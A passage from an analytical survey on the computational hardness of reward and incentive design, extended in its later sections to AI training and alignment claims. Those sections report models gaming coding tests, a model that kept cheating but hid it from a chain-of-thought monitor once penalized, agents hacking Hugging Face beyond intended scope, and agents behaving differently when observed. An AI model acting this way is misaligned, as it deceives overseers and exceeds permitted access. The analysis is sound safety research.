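In the reverse setting, the designer announces in advance how she will adjust her behaviour in response to the agent's, and the agent plans the best sequence of actions against her rule. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies this problem for an agent that may be one of several types. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the designer's best no-regret rule, although the one-round problem with several types is NP-hard.

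The designer offers each type a long-run pattern of play, chosen so that no type prefers another type's pattern. If the agent departs from all of these patterns, the designer switches to a no-swap-regret rule. Every no-regret rule gives the agent at least the options that a no-swap-regret rule does, and the designer can add any others. The possible offers therefore satisfy a manageable set of linear constraints.

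Without the no-regret requirement, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have an efficient method only when the game or the number of types is small. A central step of their approach is deciding whether some rule can hold every type to a given payoff, which they prove is NP-hard in general.

### Adjusting rewards by gradient steps

In bilevel reinforcement learning, the designer starts with a reward function and trains an agent on it, often in simulation. She estimates how a small change in the rewards would affect her result, adjusts the rewards in the direction that improves it, and repeats.

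Suppose she sets one number $x$, the agent picks one number $y$ to maximize $g(x,y)$, and she gets $f(x,y)$. If the agent's best response $y^*$ changes smoothly with $x$, the slope of her result is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 g/\partial x\,\partial y}{\partial^2 g/\partial y^2}.$$

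For example, if a driver picks a speed $y$ to maximize $-(y-50)^2/2 - xy$, where $x$ is the fine per unit of speed, the best response is $50 - x$, so raising $x$ by 1 lowers the speed by 1. With many variables, calculating this rate of change involves inverting a matrix with one row per policy parameter. A policy with one parameter for each combination of 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,000 parameters, so the matrix has 100 million entries.

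Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the matrix. Their designer pays several agents, each of which solves its own MDP, and cares about their joint behaviour. For one agent, let $x$ be the payments and $\theta$ the parameters of the policy she predicts. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be her value minus the cost of the payments. Let $q(x,\theta)$ be what the predicted policy earns the agent minus what its best policy would earn, so $q$ is zero if the prediction is a best response and negative otherwise. Each step moves $x$ and $\theta$ together in the direction

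$$\nabla f + \lambda \nabla q, \qquad \lambda = \max\Bigl(0,\ \alpha - \frac{\langle \nabla f, \nabla q\rangle}{\|\nabla q\|^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is fixed. If the step leaves the allowed range, the algorithm moves to the nearest allowed point.

Following $\nabla f$ alone would make the designer predict the policy she likes best, even if the agent would never follow it. $\lambda$ is large enough that each small step also raises $q$, which brings the prediction closer to a best response. Raising the payment on an action increases a policy's value in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, so $\lambda\nabla q$ raises the payments on actions that the predicted policy takes more often than the agent's best policy does. Because the designer chooses $\theta$ as well as $x$, the method addresses the optimistic version of the problem.

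A designer can also adapt rewards during training just to help the agent learn the original task faster. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) does this by tailoring rewards to the agent's current policy.

### What the convergence proofs assume

The slope formula divides by the curvature of the agent's problem, $\partial^2 g/\partial y^2$, so it fails where the curvature is zero. Many convergence proofs therefore assume the agent's problem is strongly convex, as *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) points out. For an agent that minimizes a cost, this means the curvature never falls below some positive number, so the best response is unique and changes smoothly.

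An ordinary MDP doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it may have several best policies. A common remedy is to regularize the agent's problem by adding a bonus of $\tau$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choice at each step. The best response then becomes unique and smooth, like that of the noisy agents in the section on budgets, but the bonus slightly changes the agent's objective. Under the original rewards, the new best response can fall short of the optimum by up to $\tau\ln|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$. With five actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is about 1.6.

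*On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related penalty, the KL divergence, to keep the agent's policy close to a reference policy. The paper also explains that standard results for bilevel problems assume gradient estimates that are correct on average, but estimates in bilevel reinforcement learning are biased because of the MDP's dynamics.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) lists further assumptions in earlier work, such as smoothness, regularity conditions and policies of a particular form. Most of these analyses also assume that the agent has no constraints of its own, such as a safety limit. Wei and colleagues allow the agent to have several best responses, and their proof relies instead on how smoothly an MDP's values vary with the policy parameters.

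### Stationary points and best designs

Even when all the assumptions hold, these proofs typically guarantee only a stationary point, where the designer's result has zero slope in every direction or she could improve it only by leaving the allowed range. The best design is normally a stationary point, but so are other local optima and points in flat regions.

In the route example, suppose fines cost the designer 0.01 per unit to administer, and the agent is regularized with $\tau = 0.1$. Without fines, the agent takes A 99.995 per cent of the time, and the designer gets about −5. A small fine on A improves her expected value by only 0.00045 per unit, which doesn't cover the cost, and a fine on B or C makes things worse. A gradient method that starts with no fines therefore never adds any, even though fines of 4.5 on A and 3.5 on B would give her about 2.8.

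We should not expect a general method that avoids this problem. If the agent responds exactly, an efficient algorithm that always found the best rewards would solve the NP-hard design problems of the earlier sections. Starting from many rewards and keeping the best result often helps, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best rewards.

Recent methods for general bilevel problems have similar targets. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) adds a penalty for the agent's shortfall to the designer's objective and finds a nearly stationary point of the penalized objective. This point also satisfies the original problem's KKT conditions up to a small error $\varepsilon$.

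*Improved KKT Complexity for First-Order Bilevel Optimization under Weak Lower-Level Convexity* (2026) reports that when the agent's problem is convex but not strongly convex, Lu and Mei's methods need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a weaker kind of approximate KKT point. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100 million steps. Much less is known about agents whose problem isn't convex.

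### How many steps are unavoidable

NP-hardness concerns the best design, but even a stationary point can take many steps to reach. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) proves a lower bound for methods that use only gradients and change a variable only after some gradient has pointed in its direction. On the worst inputs, such methods need at least on the order of

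$$\kappa^{3/2}\,\varepsilon^{-2}$$

gradient evaluations to bring the slope below $\varepsilon$. The condition number $\kappa$ compares the largest curvature in the problem with the smallest curvature of the agent's part. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 10 million evaluations for $\kappa = 100$ and 10 billion for $\kappa = 10{,}000$. If the agent's curvature comes only from a weak regularizer, $\kappa$ is usually large. A designer who weakens the regularizer to make the simulated agent more realistic may therefore have to accept a much longer computation.

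*On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) finds only a few papers with lower bounds for bilevel problems. The bound above applies only to agents with strongly convex objectives. It grows without limit as the objective's curvature approaches zero, which suggests but doesn't prove that agents without a regularizer are even harder to design for.

If the agent's problem is smooth but has several peaks, a small change by the designer can make the result jump. Suppose the designer sets $x$ and the agent picks $y$ to maximize $-(y^2-1)^2 + xy$. The best response jumps from near −1 to near 1 as $x$ goes from slightly negative to slightly positive. An agent that learns by small steps may stay near −1 after $x$ turns positive, because that is still a local peak. The designer would then be measuring slopes at a response that is no longer the agent's best.

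## What the theorems say about penalties for AI systems

Engineers train many AI systems by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Writers on AI safety have argued, without using complexity theory, that such penalties fail against a capable optimizer. The theorems in the earlier sections support part of that argument, but not its most worrying step, which depends on something their models leave out.

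### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that if designers penalize an agent's favourite plan, the agent may turn to the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. Whatever made the original plan attractive probably makes similar plans attractive too.

His example is an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. When it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin, the programmers penalize that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. Later patches lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to plan an advertising campaign for the drug. After the last patch it behaves well, until it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

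Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The agent has to search for whatever achieves its goal. The domain has to be too rich for the designers to describe every relevant alternative, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could check each square. The designers also have to be unable to define exactly what they value, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win and programs therefore don't need endless patches.

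In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed, but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes a goal minus ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He believed workable systems would not maximize an explicitly defined goal at all. Yudkowsky replied that he expected Christiano's preferred alternative, agents guided by human approval, to end up as maximizers too.

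### Patching one response at a time

The route example is a small case of the same pattern, but the patching ends quickly there because there are only three routes. More generally, if the designer puts a prohibitive fine on each bad response when it appears, the agent never repeats one. The designer needs no foresight, and the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are bad responses.

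But there may be far too many rounds, and each bad response can do harm before she fines it. If an exploit has 50 details, each with two options the agent can choose between, fining one exact version at a time could take $2^{50}$ rounds, while a single fine on their common feature would take one. The designer's main problem here is to describe that feature so that a detector can check for it.

NP-hardness affects a designer trying to work out a good scheme in advance. Even checking a prediction of the agent's response is coNP-complete if the agent solves Knapsack, and finding the best scheme can be NP-hard even when the response is easy to predict, as in bilevel linear programs. The theorems strengthen Yudkowsky's argument in one respect, because a designer may be unable to foresee the agent's next move even if she knows every option and every reward.

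The theorems in the earlier sections all fix the set $Y$ of possible responses, so they do not cover new options that appear as the system becomes more capable. A designer with unlimited computing power could solve all the NP-hard problems and still set no penalty on altering brains if her model did not include that option. The theorems also do not imply that the next response will resemble the blocked one, which requires the further assumption that similar plans earn similar rewards.

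### How AI training differs from the models

A common way to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process differs in several ways from the settings the theorems assume.

The theorems express running time in terms of the size of the full problem description, which is often a table of states and actions. A language model that writes 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible answers. Even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states would take far too long on a table of that size. In this respect, real design problems can be harder than the theorems suggest, unless their structure allows a much shorter description.

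In most of the models, the agent already has its own rewards, as a driver does, and the designer pays to change them. When training an AI system, the designer writes the reward function herself and can set a penalty of a million as easily as a penalty of one, so the budget problem that Zhang and Parkes proved NP-hard mostly disappears. If she could calculate the value $d(y)$ of every output, she could use $d$ as the reward and would need no penalties.

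She lacks $d$. The reward model only estimates it from a limited number of comparisons, and a penalty can depend only on what a detector picks up. She is like the city whose cameras cannot distinguish B from C.

Trained systems also don't compute exact best responses. A model may never try the exploit that would give it the most reward, so a flawed penalty may work for a while, then fail after further training or with the next model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization against a reward model at first improved true performance and then reduced it.

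Finally, the theorems concern worst cases. Their hard instances encode logical formulas or graphs, and the penalties that engineers set may not resemble them. An agent doesn't make the designer's problem harder just by optimizing, because the problem already assumes that the agent searches for the best response in $Y$. Whether the problem is a hard instance depends on which responses exist and what they are worth. Yao (2025) objects in *The Alignment Trap* that a capable system turns every deployment into a worst case by searching for edge cases, but this confuses the edge cases an agent searches for with hard instances of the design problem.

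### A penalty that shifted an exploit

Großmann cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as evidence that training against a monitor can encourage concealment. Baker's team trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The model often described such plans in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, so a second model could detect them there. The team then added a penalty for reasoning that this monitor flagged. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

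For example, suppose honest work earns the model 6, cheating earns it 10, and the penalty for flagged cheating is 10. Open cheating is then worth 0, honest work 6, and concealed cheating still 10. Raising the penalty to a million would still leave concealed cheating as the model's best option, as with the penalty on route A alone.

The penalty failed because it covered only one of two ways to earn the same reward. Computational hardness did not contribute. The researchers could find out how the model would respond by training it, which is how they discovered the problem.

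An agent may also respond in a way its designers never considered. Großmann quotes an investigation by the evaluator METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and concluded that it should continue.

### Ways around the hardness

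A designer often needs only an adequate penalty, which can be easy to find. Banihashem and colleagues proved that it is hard to find the smallest change to a reward function that keeps an agent from taking forbidden actions. But large penalties on those actions also work if every state has a permitted action, and the size of the change may not matter in training.

A designer can also reduce the agent's options. Arbital recommends that AI systems choose from a list of approved strategies instead of from everything not yet forbidden. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) supports this with a theorem. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the first while lowering the second. If the agent may use any policy, only trivial pairs are unhackable, such as two that rank all policies identically. The paper concludes that designers who rely on rewards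 have to limit either the set of policies or the optimization.

A hackable reward can still have a good optimum. In the route example, penalties of 4.1 on A and 3.5 on B leave the agent with 5.9 from A, 5.5 from B and 6 from C, so its best response is C. But an agent that has tried only A and B would move from B to A, which raises its own reward by 0.4 and lowers the designer's value from −4 to −5. Hackability therefore matters more for a half-trained agent than for the exact optimizer that the complexity theorems assume.

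Lists of approved actions have limits too, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, and a hundred actions allow $10^{20}$ sequences of ten. Großmann cites Glukhov and colleagues, who showed that someone can combine a model's individually safe answers to reveal harmful information.

A third approach is to have AI systems search for failures before deployment. If a failure occurs in one output in a million, a tester who samples at random needs about three million outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A system that looks for failures deliberately may need far fewer. Any exploit it finds proves the penalty is inadequate, but finding none proves little unless the system searches at least as well as the agent does. Tests are also less informative if the agent behaves differently during them. Großmann cites a finding by Kale and colleagues that monitoring is less reliable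 when agents know they are being observed.

The designer need not rely on search if she can prove a bound that covers every response, as Weninger does for knapsack interdiction. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal aims for a similar guarantee for AI systems by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, which is hard to ensure in an open environment.

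### Where the hardness still matters

When the available schemes are limited, finding an adequate one can be NP-hard even if the designer doesn't need to minimize its cost. Sugishita and Carvalho proved this for a designer who sets a single price, and Letchford and colleagues proved it for a designer who needs a commitment that works against every agent type.

Even an approximately optimal solution can be too hard for the designer to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that no efficient algorithm can avoid a constant loss per round against certain learning agents. Gan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation in general when the designer uses memoryless strategies to persuade far-sighted agents. Both results assume P ≠ NP.

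These theorems fit some parts of AI governance better than they fit training. For example, a website or regulator may have to set one scheme of fees and penalties for AI agents from many developers. It cannot rewrite the agents' rewards and may not know them, and the law may limit its penalties. This is close to the problem of choosing one commitment for several types of agent. If the website or regulator must also learn about the types from behaviour alone, the exponential regret that Bollini and colleagues proved is a further obstacle.

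### How much people and AI systems have to communicate

Some recent papers use complexity theory or the theory of incentives to draw much broader conclusions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a communication problem. Its later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces.

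In the model, $N$ people and AI systems start with different beliefs and exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on which of $D$ states the world is in. The parties agree on an objective if their expected values for it differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they have to exchange on the order of

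$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however much computing power they have. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.001, this is about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, apart from a constant factor. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or parties is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. For a certain class of protocols, the cost also grows in proportion to $D$, which can be very large. These results support Nayebi's advice to agree on a small set of values, but they don't show that alignment on such a set is hard.

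The claim about reward hacking relies mainly on a result about rare events. If two agents' beliefs differ only by about $e^{-D}$, they need on the order of $e^{D}$ random samples to notice. But a difference that small changes an objective's expected value by an equally small amount, so it matters only if the rare event is so harmful that $\varepsilon$ must also be tiny. More importantly, nobody in the model sets or maximizes a reward. The theorem shows that random sampling misses rare states. It is plausible that an optimizer will find and exploit them, but that is an extra assumption.

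Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to agree on a single objective, even with a tolerance of 1/2. This figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so agreement may take fewer steps.

### Checking a finished system

Yao claims to prove in five independent ways that alignment is impossible. The soundest proof concerns checking an existing system. Given a logical formula with $m$ variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is always safe only if every assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding this is coNP-complete.

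Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, but the proof covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$. Yao says that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most $10^{-9}$, which he places in the intractable range. However, $10^{-9}$ is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, and a tester can then try every input, since there are at most about 540 million. For larger $m$, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below $10^{-9}$. Such tests give little assurance against an attacker who looks for the remaining failures, but the theorem addresses a different problem.

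Some of the other proofs contain errors. Yao argues that safe neural networks have measure zero, which means that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing one. But if a network's safety margin is larger than required and varies continuously with the parameters, as the proof assumes, all sufficiently similar networks are safe too, so the safe set has positive measure. In the paper's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1 per cent.

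Another theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. This is false, because a technique could replace every policy with one that always takes a safe default action. The resulting system would be safe but useless, so a correct theorem would have to require that the techniques preserve the system's usefulness.

### Effort on what nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ aspects of quality, of which the evaluation measures only $K$. If the designer gives aspect $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it with a weight of $r_i$, the agent acts as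 if its weight were

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if not}.$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's values. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured aspects than the designer would like, and usually puts less, so the designer always gets less than the best possible result.

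The theorem doesn't show how much less. Suppose there are two equally important aspects, with $w_i = 1$, and the evaluation measures only the first, with $r_1 = 1$. The quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The designer prefers an even split. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20, and total quality falls by 5 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 per cent. But if $\lambda$ stays at 0.5 and the designer lowers $r_1$ to 0.01, the split is almost even and the loss nearly disappears. The model allows this because it assumes that the weight the agent puts on the designer's values doesn't depend on the reward, which may not be true in real training.

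Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that must be evaluated separately. Ten tools give 55 aspects of quality if every pair interacts, and a hundred give 5,050. If evaluators can cover five aspects per tool, coverage falls from 91 to 10 per cent.

The growing loss does not follow from their model. With many equally important aspects, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same square-root rule, the loss is 5.1 per cent when the evaluation covers half of the aspects, 3.5 per cent when it covers a tenth and 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because the few measured aspects draw little effort away from the rest. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the loss first rises to about 40 per cent as coverage falls, then approaches zero as coverage does.

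They are also wrong to treat a single overall score as measuring only one aspect of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. A score equal to the designer's true value would give the agent exactly the right incentive. The quality of the incentive depends on how closely the score tracks her values, which a single number can do well or badly.

Agents with more tools may still hack more in practice. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality of the aspects of its work that the evaluation ignores. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would start trying to make its work harder to evaluate, though they say they have not proved this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that reward hacking is an inevitable consequence of optimizing under limited information.

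### From worst cases to "not solvable"

Großmann argues, without proving a new theorem, that people cannot define a single target for alignment, that nobody can guarantee in general that a system meets a given target, and that aligned systems could together still harm society. Complexity theory supports the second claim. Agarwal (2026), whom Großmann cites, shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple neural network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

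These results rule out a method that can check every system, but a designer who can choose what to build needs only a system that she can check. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely write programs they can prove will stop. Großmann accepts that worst-case results do not cover every restricted system and that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved. "Not solvable" in the paper's title therefore means that no general guarantee is available for open-ended use, a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

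The paper's more practical argument does not depend on complexity theory. If a penalty reduces failures to one in a million uses, a system used a billion times still fails about 1,000 times, and one failure may spread to other systems. Großmann therefore recommends that developers and institutions keep monitoring AI systems after deployment and prepare to respond quickly to harm, instead of relying on a single certification.
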